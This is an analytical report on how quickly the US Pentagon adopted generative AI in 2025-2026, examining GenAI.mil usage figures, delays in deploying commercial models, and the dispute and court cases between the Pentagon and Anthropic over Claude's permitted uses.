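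The spending argument may not hold for much longer. If Congress grants the $55 billion requested for autonomous warfare, that alone would be more than 5% of a budget the size of 2026's $1 trillion. Scharre's point about culture would still apply, since brigades would still have to learn how to use the drones.

### Ding on diffusion and national power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studies how technology adoption affects a country's power. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) draws on the history of Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan, according to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025). In Wang's interview *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (2025), Ding said that the leaders of past industrial revolutions had spread general-purpose technologies across their whole economies, helped by education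 and training that gave many people the relevant skills. They had not necessarily monopolized the most advanced inventions.

Officials who want faster adoption can cite Ding, whose concern is close to Jake Sullivan's worry about leaving the best team off the field. But Ding's explanation rests on schools and skills, which take years to build, so a leader who accepts his argument has good reason to want diffusion but no quick way to bring it about by order.

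Ding thinks China is much worse at diffusion than most accounts imply, according to Lawfare's introduction to an interview with him. If he is right, someone who counts Chinese patents or leading models would overestimate how much AI Chinese organizations use. This is a useful but indirect warning about the PLA. Ding (2023) told the US Senate's intelligence committee that his evidence concerned economic growth and had "less bearing" on other ways AI could affect national security. A government that struggles to spread software among millions of small firms might still install it in its own ministries.

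### Three Pentagon strategies in four years

Hegseth's January 2026 memo was the Pentagon's third AI strategy in four years, after a responsible AI strategy in June 2022 and a data, analytics and AI adoption strategy in November 2023. This repetition may be evidence that leaders cannot speed up adoption just by declaring it urgent.

The count alone is weak evidence. The 2022 strategy was mainly about using AI safely. ChatGPT appeared five months later and gave officials something new to plan for, and the Trump administration would probably have wanted its own strategy anyway.

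It is more telling that Hegseth was still trying to end duplicate security approvals more than a year after CDAO's reviewers had recommended it. He has also called the buying of new weapons technology "unacceptably slow", according to the Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI*. The persistence of the problem supports the belief that institutions resist change. It doesn't show that they will resist Hegseth too, because his memo sets deadlines and names people responsible for meeting them.

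### Causes other than China

Those who accept that adoption sped up can point to several causes unrelated to China, the simplest being that the products improved. The chatbots of 2023 often invented facts and could do little with an office's own files, so a cautious agency lost little by waiting. Agencies would lose more by waiting for a later model that can summarize a long contract or write working code, so officials would approve it sooner even if the perceived threat from China had not changed.

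Low prices may also have sped up adoption, because agencies don't have to fight for funding if a tool is cheap enough. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US agencies a year's use of their chatbots for $1. Competition among the developers helps explain these offers, since a company may find it hard to win government customers back once a rival's product becomes their standard tool. The Pentagon's four parallel contracts kept that competition going.

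Staff also learned to use AI at home. A study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, although it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The agency bans of 2023 also suggest that staff were already trying to use AI at work, since IT departments have little reason to block websites that nobody is trying to open.

Private companies give a rough idea of how quickly organizations adopt AI without a military rival. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, an analysis of a US Census Bureau survey, found that 18% of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share was 50% to 60%. Workers used AI in 23% of all firms, more than the 18% above, so staff in some firms probably started using AI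 before management adopted it.

These figures also support the view that organizations are slow to adopt AI. Three years after ChatGPT's release, most American firms had not adopted AI for any business function, and 57% of those that had used it in three functions or fewer. But the survey is a poor measure for the Pentagon as a whole, which would have counted as an adopter as early as 2017, when it began using AI to analyze drone video in Project Maven.

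Domestic politics is harder to separate from rivalry. The Trump administration favored deregulation in general and wanted a larger military. The Brennan Center puts the increase in the Pentagon's 2026 budget at more than 13%. More money and fewer rules would speed up many purchases, including AI. Yet officials often defended both policies by pointing to China. Anyone who credits politics rather than rivalry has to show that the administration would have done the same without a Chinese competitor to cite.

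### The race as a story

Some critics think the race is largely a story told by people who tend to profit from it. In 2018, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and Stephen Cave warned that talk of an AI race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China was racing the United States to superintelligence, but that the claim had become a powerful argument in American policy.

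The research group AI Now Institute (2025) makes a related argument in a text included in the record of a House hearing. It describes how joint initiatives by government, the military and technology companies turned the race from an occasional talking point into an established position. As a result, officials came to treat AI companies as strategic national assets, which affected policy on competition, privacy and industrial support.

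Some of those who invoke competition with China have a commercial interest in AI. The foreign-policy magazine Responsible Statecraft names two groups that have used the China argument in Washington, the Hill and Valley Forum and the Meta-funded American Edge Project. The magazine suggests that the argument lets lobbyists portray almost any regulation of AI as unpatriotic. The Brennan Center reports that Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which supplies AI to the Pentagon, has said that the West "has empirically lost deterrence" against China because of excessive regulation and bureaucracy.

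An article in Lawfare objects to the race metaphor on other grounds. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan compares the contest with the space race, which for most people ended when Americans landed on the Moon. AI has no finish line, so nobody can say what winning would mean. This matters for adoption because officials cannot judge how much risk to accept to gain a month without knowing what happens at the end of the race.

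These critics may be right about the story of a race, but that doesn't settle whether rivalry sped up adoption, because a mistaken belief in a race can speed it up too. To show that rivalry made no difference, they would need evidence that the companies could have sold as much, as quickly, by promising only to save time and money. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is about developing superintelligence, and a Chinese government with no interest in that could still be buying ordinary models for its army as fast as it can.

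### Where the three views disagree

Supporters of each view should expect to find different things on the following five points.

| Point | Rivalry with China speeds adoption | Organizations set the pace | Other causes sped up adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of use | Use deepens quickly, most of all in units that prepare for war with China | Many people log in, but few change how they work | Use is heavy wherever a tool is good and cheap, whether or not the unit's work concerns China |
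| Length of lag | Lags shrink as the perceived threat grows, and more in the armed forces than elsewhere | Access comes sooner, but changes in how people work still take years | Lags shrink about as much in hospitals, banks and civilian agencies |
| Reach into operations | Combat and intelligence tools get priority | Office tools come first, and AI that threatens a force's main task or a powerful group comes last | Tasks that resemble civilian work come first, because companies already sell products for them |
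| China's actual pace | Fast, because leaders in Beijing feel the same pressure | Slower than plans and tenders suggest | Uneven, depending on cheap domestic models and local politics |
| Cause | Leaders' fear of falling behind | Money, skills, approval rules and resistance to change | Better products, low prices, habits from home, domestic politics and competition among vendors |

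## How far Pentagon staff use the chatbots they were given

More than half of the Pentagon's staff had used GenAI.mil by September 2026, but it is much less clear how many use it regularly. Officials have counted several different groups as "users", and some of their figures contradict each other.

### From NIPRGPT to GenAI.mil

The Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT in June 2024, partly to keep staff from putting sensitive data into public chatbots. More than 80,000 members of the Air Force and Space Force tried it within three months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. People in the other services could also log in, and by December 2025 more than 700,000 people across the Pentagon had used it, an Air Force spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*.

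The Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025, citing cybersecurity and data concerns. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*, an Army technology chief said his service was moving from experiments to everyday use and wanted firmer rules first. Comanse reported that the Army's own chatbot, CamoGPT, had 75,000 users by August 2025. Thousands of people used it on a typical day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out as Pentagon embraces more commercial genAI* (2026). If both figures are right, most CamoGPT users probably did not use it daily.

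On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil to the whole department. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* reports that a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on staff screens, and that people in one Army office wondered whether someone had hacked their computers. The same day, Hegseth wrote to the workforce that AI should be "in your battle rhythm every single day".

GenAI.mil is approved for Impact Level 5, so staff may enter sensitive unclassified data. Gemini was its only chatbot until ChatGPT and Grok were added at the end of August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

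A supply officer could upload a long regulation and ask which paragraph covers late deliveries. The software finds the relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Staff can also have the chatbot search the web or do longer research, and they can return to earlier conversations, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). Since the spring of 2026, they have built their own agents on GenAI.mil for repetitive tasks.

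Some of GenAI.mil's early growth came from people who already had a chatbot. The Air Force closed NIPRGPT three weeks after the new site opened, months earlier than planned, and gave users no tool for exporting their data. The Marine Corps also dropped its older products. The Navy called GenAI.mil its "mandated platform". By early February 2026, five of the six armed services had adopted it, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The exception was the Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security and was developing its own chatbot. The Army adopted GenAI.mil but kept CamoGPT for research, along with a separate service that offered more than 23 commercial models.

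### The published counts

Officials have given usage counts in speeches, press releases and testimony. The table draws on two further reports of speeches, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* and *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*. It also uses the War Department's announcement of the classified-network agreements, a June notice from CDAO (2026), and Kelley's (2026) *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. The other rows come from sources introduced earlier.

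| Date in 2026 | Who gave the figure | Figure | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | A Pentagon official (DefenseScoop) | 1.1 million | "unique users" to date |
| 23 April | Jacob Glassman, a research official (DefenseScoop) | Over 1.2 million | "discrete users" |
| 14 May | Cameron Stanley, head of CDAO (Stanley) | Over 1.2 million | "users" |
| May | Press release (War Department) | Over 1.3 million | Personnel who "have used the platform" |
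| June | Emil Michael, chief technology officer (DefenseScoop) | 1.5 million | People "using AI every day" |
| 23 June | Press release (CDAO) | Over 1.6 million | Personnel who "have used GenAI.mil" |
| 2 July (reported) | The Pentagon's AI chief (Kelley) | Almost 1.7 million | "users" |
| 22 September | James Mazol, a research official (Harper) | 1.7 million | Personnel who "have used GenAI.mil" |
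| 22 September | Mazol (Harper) | About 500,000 | "power users", who seem to use AI "pretty much every day" |
| 24 September (reported) | A top Pentagon official (Graham) | Over 2 million | "users in one week" |

Most of these figures are running totals of everyone who has ever used the site, so they cannot fall. Someone who logged in once in December because of the pop-up and never came back would still count in September.

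The number of users grew unevenly. It reached 1.1 million in the first eight weeks, while Hegseth's order was new and the Air Force was closing NIPRGPT, then grew by only about 100,000 in the next eleven weeks. Growth picked up soon after the tools for building agents arrived, with nearly half a million users added between late April and the start of July. Mazol's figure in late September was about the same as the early July figure, so either few people joined over the summer or he was repeating an old number.

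The last figure in the table is the hardest to reconcile with the others. More than two million people cannot have used the site in one week if only 1.7 million had ever used it. Mazol's number may have been out of date, because ChatGPT and Grok had been added three weeks earlier and could have brought in several hundred thousand new people. Or the weekly figure may have counted a person who tried all three chatbots as three users, in which case it is useless as a count of people. As of early December 2026, officials do not seem to have published a later total that would show which explanation is right.

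Companies have added to the confusion between access and use. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* described the site as "used by 3 million civilian and military personnel". Roughly 3 million people had access, but the Pentagon was then reporting about 1 million users.

### How many people use it every day

Michael told an audience at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that 1.5 million of 3.5 million people were "using AI every day". The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* repeated the claim as 1.5 million "daily users". Three months later, Mazol put the number of near-daily users at about half a million. Michael was probably speaking loosely about everyone who had tried the site, though use may instead have fallen by two thirds over the summer. CDAO's total in the month he spoke was 1.6 million, so his wording would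 mean that almost everyone who had ever logged in was using AI daily.

The number of prompts, meaning questions or instructions typed into the chatbot, also counts against Michael's wording. In May the Pentagon's research office reported more than 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users, according to CDO Magazine. That is about 44 prompts per user in a little over five months, or roughly two a week. It averages about half a million prompts per working day since the launch, so even at one prompt per person, only half a million people could have used the chatbot on an average working day.

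This makes Mazol's figure of half a million more believable than Michael's 1.5 million, but it may still be too high. If 500,000 people sent ten prompts each working day, they would reach 57 million in less than three weeks. Unless use grew several times over during the summer, many of Mazol's "power users", a term he did not define, were probably sending one or two prompts a day.

The shares also depend on the size of the workforce, which Mazol put at 3 million and Michael at 3.5 million. Michael's figure would lower the share who had used GenAI.mil by September from 57% to 49%, and the share using generative AI nearly every day from 17% to 14%. Contractors do not obviously explain the difference between the two workforce estimates, because DefenseScoop's figure of more than 3 million already includes them.

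Glassman doubted that use would ever reach 100%, because the department employs many mechanics and others who seldom sit at a computer. The share of office staff who use the chatbots would therefore be a better measure than the share of all personnel, but officials have not given that figure.

### Growth from an uncertain baseline

Officials often compare these figures with an earlier total of 80,000 users, but they disagree about when that was the total. Michael gave it as the number of AI users in December 2025. Mazol said "roughly 80,000" people were using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office in January 2025. The same number of people tried the Air Force's NIPRGPT in its first three months, in the summer of 2024, and officials may have been reusing that figure ever since.

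NIPRGPT alone had reached more than 700,000 people by December 2025, so the figure of 80,000, whatever its origin, cannot be the number who had ever tried a Pentagon chatbot by then.

The growth estimate depends heavily on the baseline. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, used Michael's numbers, which put the growth in use at almost nineteenfold in six months. Measured from NIPRGPT's 700,000, the number of people who had ever used such a tool had grown about two and a half times by September. If the 80,000 were regular users, they should be compared with Mazol's half a million, which gives roughly sixfold growth. Growth of two to six times seems much easier to defend than nineteenfold, and would still be fast for so large an organization.

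The Pentagon presented the launch as part of an international contest. "There is no prize for second place in the global race for AI dominance," Michael said in the War Department's (2025) announcement. But in June he said so many people had taken up the tool because they already used AI in their private lives and "it just wasn't available at work". He said the department was catching up with what was "basic in the commercial world". His explanation fits the view that habits from home and better products drove use, but it doesn't show whether fear of China made leaders offer the tool sooner.

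Glassman described two other pressures, the loss of staff through a deferred resignation program and the extra work the war with Iran had given everyone. He said staff were "pressurized" to use the new tools. Both pressures give an office good reason to try a chatbot, regardless of rivalry with China.

### What staff do with it, and the time they save

Most of the uses that staff described to DefenseScoop in December were administrative: emails, memos, award nominations and performance reviews. Some also used the chatbot to write orders. Michael said in June that at this level the department was talking about "the average employee", not troops in Central Command, which was running the war with Iran. A GenAI.mil task force has since begun helping combat units, including the 82nd Airborne Division, streamline their work, according to Collins's *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating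 Pentagon's AI Transformation* (2026). Still, the user counts are mainly evidence about office work, where proponents of both views skeptical of China's role expected adoption to come first.

Michael's main example of time saved was the reports that the Pentagon must write for Congress. He said staff could load the source papers into the chatbot and finish a draft in five hours instead of 200. Glassman described a short-staffed team that, after about a week with GenAI.mil, said it had produced its best report in five years. Neither named a report, and Michael did not say whether anyone had timed the work.

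Congress required about 1,400 such reports in 2020, according to GAO data that Rogelberg cites. If Michael's figure of 195 hours saved held for every report, the Pentagon would free about 273,000 hours a year, the work of some 130 full-time employees in a department of three million. That saving would be well worth having, but it would hardly change how the Pentagon works, and the time officials spend checking the drafts would reduce it.

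The department has made larger claims in press releases. In May and again in June, it wrote that staff were "cutting many tasks from months to days", without naming the tasks. The June notice also announced that GAMECHANGER, a search engine for more than 50,000 defense policy documents, would move to GenAI.mil. The department says GAMECHANGER often cuts research "from months down to hours", but the tool predates GenAI.mil, so those savings don't show what the new chatbots achieved.

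Glassman told DefenseScoop that there won't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains, and compared the problem to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with computers. The total effect may well be impossible to measure, but a smaller test would be easy enough. Two teams could write similar reports, one with the chatbot and one without, and reviewers who didn't know which team had used it could count the hours and errors.

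**Agents.** Staff have built many agents, but officials have given different counts. On 23 April, Glassman said staff had built 100,000 in about two weeks. Three weeks later, Stanley told Congress that the site had "deployed over 60,000". The May press release referred to "hundreds of thousands". Stanley may have left out agents that were built but never used, which would explain why his number is lower than Glassman's. That would not explain the higher figure in the press release, which also used the word "deploying".

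How often people ran the agents is more informative than how many they built. The research office reported more than 870,000 agent sessions in May. That averages about nine sessions per agent if there were 100,000 agents, and fewer if there were really several hundred thousand. Some agents may have been in constant use, but most people who built one probably tried it a few times and then stopped using it.

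### The quality of the answers

By June 2026, the Pentagon had not disclosed error rates, accuracy measures or any internal assessment of GenAI.mil's output, according to The Next Web. The Pentagon did not respond to Rogelberg's request for comment. The number of prompts alone does not measure whether the work improved, because a user who has to ask a question four times before getting a usable answer adds four prompts to the total.

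At the launch, the department promised that checking answers against Google Search would make them reliable and "dramatically" reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, but it gave no measurements to support this. A defense official told DefenseScoop that drawing on stored web pages by default was "catastrophic for accuracy" in work that needs verifiable sources. Staff could turn the feature off, but the official thought an average user would not know to look for the setting.

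Other early users were just as divided. A senior Army official thought Gemini was one of the best models the Pentagon had supplied, perhaps the best. An infantry corporal used it to write procedures for his whole company and found it covered points he had missed, but he warned colleagues to check everything. A reservist got 60-day training plans that were acceptable but lacked the proper military terms and contained some "AI slop". A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force refused to use the tool until someone explained which tasks it was for. Another official said people were "furious" that the tool could do less than NIPRGPT, which the Air Force was about to shut down.

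These few accounts, mostly anonymous, come from the first ten days, before the site had agents or a choice of models. They show that some staff already had specific uses for a chatbot, while others logged in because they were ordered to or did not log in at all. They cannot show how common each opinion was.

Lack of training was a common complaint. The department had promised free courses at the launch, but a week later people told DefenseScoop that they had seen no formal training and little guidance beyond a ban on uploading personal data. By May, according to Stanley, more than 30,000 people had received training, about 2.5% of the users he counted. Michael said in June that 50,000 had signed up and that there was still a waiting list. This demand suggests that people planned to use the chatbots regularly. With so few trained, though, most users were probably working out for themselves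 when to trust the answers.

Officials have answered these doubts mostly with general assurances. Michael said that there was "risk in everything", and that the site had guardrails and clear written policies. He compared it to a web browser, which staff can also misuse and the department also governs with rules. The comparison fits misuse, such as looking up forbidden material, better than it fits mistakes, because a browser does not generate text that an officer might copy into a report. Caleb Withers, a researcher at CNAS, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the systems could be "quite unreliable" and that users might trust them too much.

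### The shortage of computing power

Stanley raised a different worry at a conference in September. "AI is getting put into everything. That scares me, mainly because of capacity," he said, according to Harper. Every answer takes computing power, and he said neither the Pentagon nor industry had enough. He wanted the department to choose models of the right size for each job, to avoid spending the most expensive computing on simple tasks. Drafting a routine email, for example, does not need a model that can work through a difficult engineering problem.

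Task Force Lima had found the same shortage in 2024. The Pentagon has asked Congress for nearly $30 billion in fiscal year 2027 for AI supercomputers and related infrastructure, under a program called AI Arsenal. Michael argued for it partly by saying that China had plenty of electricity and no local opposition to data centers. Rivalry may therefore affect funding for the chatbots more than it affects whether individual staff use them.

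The shortage also conflicts with how the Pentagon judges success. Hegseth's January memo made heavy use a basis for future funding, but Stanley now wants to make each prompt cheaper and more deliberate. If he limits access to the largest models, use could level off even though staff still want more.

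## How long commercial models take to reach US military networks

Google's Gemini reached the Pentagon's unclassified chatbot site about five months after Google won a Pentagon contract. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok each took more than a year. Approvals for classified networks seem to have become much faster in the spring of 2026, though most of the evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest. By then the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's Claude, the first of the four to reach classified work, because it and Anthropic could not agree on what the military could use Claude for.

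### The $200 million awards

In June 2025 CDAO awarded OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million, and in July it awarded Anthropic, Google and xAI agreements with the same ceiling. According to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*, the companies were to develop AI agents, but CDAO did not specify which military tasks the agents were for.

The department may pay up to $200 million under each of the four agreements, or $800 million in all. It commits money in steps, for instance by exercising an option for more work, and can stop after any of them. CDAO would reach the full amount only by exercising every option on all four agreements, which it never promised to do. It announced the ceilings but not the sums it had committed. The real total is almost certainly lower than $800 million, because the Pentagon broke with Anthropic less than eight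 months into that company's two-year agreement.

Even the full amount would be less than 0.1% of the Pentagon's yearly budget. OpenAI alone had annualized revenue of $10 billion when it won its award, so the companies probably cared more about gaining a large customer than about the first payments.

### ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil did not exist when CDAO made these awards. Measuring ChatGPT's lag from the award still makes sense because the Department of War described the launch in August 2026 as "the adoption phase" of a partnership it set up with OpenAI in 2025.

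The Department of War announced in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil. Engineers began work that month on a version that could handle controlled unclassified information, according to Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). In June an OpenAI official expected it to open in "early July", according to Kelley and Konkel's *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (2026). It opened on 31 August, about eight weeks later than the official expected, 203 days after the announcement and more than 14 months after the award.

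More than half of those 14 months had passed before the engineering began, so security testing cannot account for most of the delay. The order to launch GenAI.mil came in October 2025, and until then there was no department-wide site for ChatGPT to join. Contract terms may also have added to the delay. By that fall the Pentagon was asking Anthropic to accept all lawful uses of its model, and OpenAI announced in February that the safeguards in its own version would support "all lawful uses".

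The other 203 days went into engineering and testing. A former defense official who had taken part in such tests told Nextgov/FCW that the process was "arduous". Engineers have to build an environment separate from the commercial service and find the computing power to run it. They also track each user's security conditions, gather the data the model will draw on, and try to predict what people will ask. While DISA builds the environment, the National Security Agency (NSA) checks whether an attacker could break into it or the model could get out.

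| Model | Award | Opened on GenAI.mil | Time from award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | July 2025 | 9 December 2025 | About 5 months |
| ChatGPT | June 2025 | 31 August 2026 | Over 14 months |
| Grok | July 2025 | 31 August 2026 | Over 13 months |
| Claude | July 2025 | Never | None |

When the site opened with Gemini, officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow, Vincent reports. Staff waited 265 days for the next model. Google may have had a head start because it sells the government cloud services as well as models, and could run Gemini on its own equipment. The Pentagon also needed at least one chatbot for opening day, so Gemini had a deadline that the other models did not.

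Grok's wait is harder to explain because xAI signed its agreement to join the site around the time of the December launch, about two months before OpenAI's announcement, yet the two chatbots became available on the same day. This suggests a shared bottleneck, such as a shortage of government testers or computing power, more than a fault in either company's model. Officials may also have held one back to announce both together.

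A chatbot on GenAI.mil can also lag behind the commercial product in features. The Pentagon launched ChatGPT there with chat, file handling and a few other functions, and said that more would follow. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the lack of a way to connect GenAI.mil to other software, such as an email inbox. This estimate comes from a single anonymous source, who also complained of being unable to build agents even though the site had allowed it since the spring. Still, a launch date may mark the start of access to only a limited version of a product.

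### The 30-day target

Hegseth's January memo told CDAO to have companies' newest models in use within 30 days of public release. Checking whether CDAO met this deadline requires knowing when the company released each model and when military staff could first use it. The launch announcements for ChatGPT and Grok gave the second date but did not identify the underlying models, describing only features such as the "auto, fast and expert" modes that Lopez lists for Grok. The models that became available on 31 August could therefore have been four weeks old or a year old.

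GenAI.mil offered no models from OpenAI or xAI until 31 August. Any model that either company released between Hegseth's memo of 9 January and the end of July therefore missed the target on that site, though one released in August could have met it.

Defenders of the target could argue that other networks, such as the Army's separate service, may have received some new models sooner. They could also argue that Hegseth meant the target to apply to upgrades, and that a product's first arrival is bound to be slow because someone has to build the environment it runs in.

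Upgrades to Gemini would be the fairest test of the target, because Gemini has been on GenAI.mil since December 2025. But the Pentagon does not seem to have published when it replaced one Gemini model with another. A public list of the models on the site and the date each was added would be enough to check the target.

A new Claude model completely replaces the old one, and cloud companies and the Pentagon both test it before anyone may use it in operations, according to evidence set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The testers give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of people and with earlier baselines. If other companies' models go through the same steps, the Pentagon has 30 days to complete them for every release. It could meet that target by hiring more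 testers or by testing less, and there is no way to tell which from the target alone.

### Claude's early start on classified networks

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, between one and two years after ChatGPT's public release. Claude reached classified work well before most Pentagon staff had any commercial chatbot on their unclassified computers. It got there through a partnership with Palantir, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. Adding a model to a contractor's existing system seems to have been faster than building a new site for three million people, even though the contractor's system handled more sensitive data.

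Anthropic's own approvals came later or took longer. In March 2025 agencies started using Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security customers. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows it to support classified projects. Claude received authorization for data at Impact Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025, more than a year before ChatGPT opened on GenAI.mil at Level 5, so a lack of security approval did not keep Claude off the site.

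When GenAI.mil opened, Anthropic was the only one of its four planned suppliers whose models were used in classified work. Emil Michael later said that depending on one model was a mistake, regardless of what one thought of the company. If the military had relied on another supplier, he said, that supplier might have fallen behind its competitors and left troops with a worse tool.

### The eight agreements of May 2026

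On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put AI on its secret and top-secret networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. It added Oracle the same afternoon. Michael described the eight companies as a mixture of those that sell their own models, suppliers of open-source models (which customers can run themselves), and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon.

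Two of the eight companies, OpenAI and xAI, already had deals to supply models for classified use, according to *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*, a Reuters story published by Hiru News. The story also cites a report that Google had just agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose".

News outlets disagreed about how far the approvals had progressed. Breaking Defense wrote that the companies' AI was now approved for both levels of classified network. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight companies had full authorization or some were still on a faster path towards it, and the Pentagon did not answer its questions. The press release said that the companies "will provide resources to deploy" their products, which suggests that deployment was not yet complete. The Pentagon also did not disclose what it was paying, if anything.

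The best evidence of actual use came four months later, on 10 September, when Michael told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers. He said all the work on Maven Smart System had moved "months ago", and that Maven users had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and had also used Grok. So at least two of the eight suppliers had models in use on a classified system by September. Michael did not say how many people used them, and there seems to be no similar public statement about the other six suppliers.

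If ChatGPT was part of the switch that Michael dated to months earlier, it reached a classified targeting system before it reached the office site. That would be odd, because the review process is supposed to be stricter for more sensitive data. The most likely explanation is that Maven's users were about to lose Claude and needed a replacement, while office staff already had Gemini.

### Approval in under three months

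Companies new to this work said the military had cut the time to bring them onto secret and top-secret networks to less than three months, according to KSL's *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*, a Reuters story published on the day of the agreements. The process had previously taken 18 months or longer.

A sixfold improvement would be the largest change in deployment lag anywhere in the department, but Reuters did not name the companies or say how many had made the claim. The companies also dated the improvement from the break with Anthropic on 27 February, only 63 days before the story appeared. A company that applied after the break could have been approved by then only if the process took about two months, so some may have been describing what officials had promised them.

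The old and new figures may also measure different things. Anthropic waited eighteen months for its facility clearance, which is separate from approval to run a model on a network. A newcomer that already had its clearance, or entered through a cloud company that did, would report a shorter wait.

Any improvement was uneven. In those same months, the Pentagon took 203 days to make ChatGPT available on GenAI.mil for unclassified work. Still, Michael's account of the move to ChatGPT and Grok suggests that approvals for classified systems got faster, though by how much is unknown.

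Approvals probably became faster partly because the military needed to replace Claude before the phase-out ended. Reviewers' experience may also have helped, since people who have worked out how to test one large language model should need less time for the second. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology who used to work in the Pentagon's policy office, told DefenseScoop that Anthropic had "paved the way" for the others by going first. If so, approvals would have become faster even without the dispute, although perhaps less suddenly.

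### The dispute over Claude's permitted uses

Anthropic had sold Claude to the military under a looser usage policy than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed customers to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning the use of AI to kill without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits, as the government accepted in court.

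The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and agree to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limits in emails to Michael between December and March. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen, which could be legal and still do great harm. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found the terms unacceptable.

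The Pentagon held that the elected government should make military decisions within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto over them. Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He objected that a commander under attack could hardly wait for that call. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software contractor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

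On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

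The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on it. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and told all military contractors to end any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

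### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had invoked two different laws, so on 9 March Anthropic filed two cases.

The California case concerned Trump's order to the agencies, Hegseth's order to contractors, and a power that Congress created in 2010 to keep saboteurs out of the military's computer systems. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that Judge Rita Lin blocked these measures in late March while the case continued, and that the administration appealed.

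Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it, and had given the company no fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war, but had conceded by the time of the ruling that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, since Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential and Michael had kept negotiating. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers and to end its contracts lawfully.

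The second case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because it concerned a 2018 supply-chain law. In April the court refused to suspend the designation. It weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

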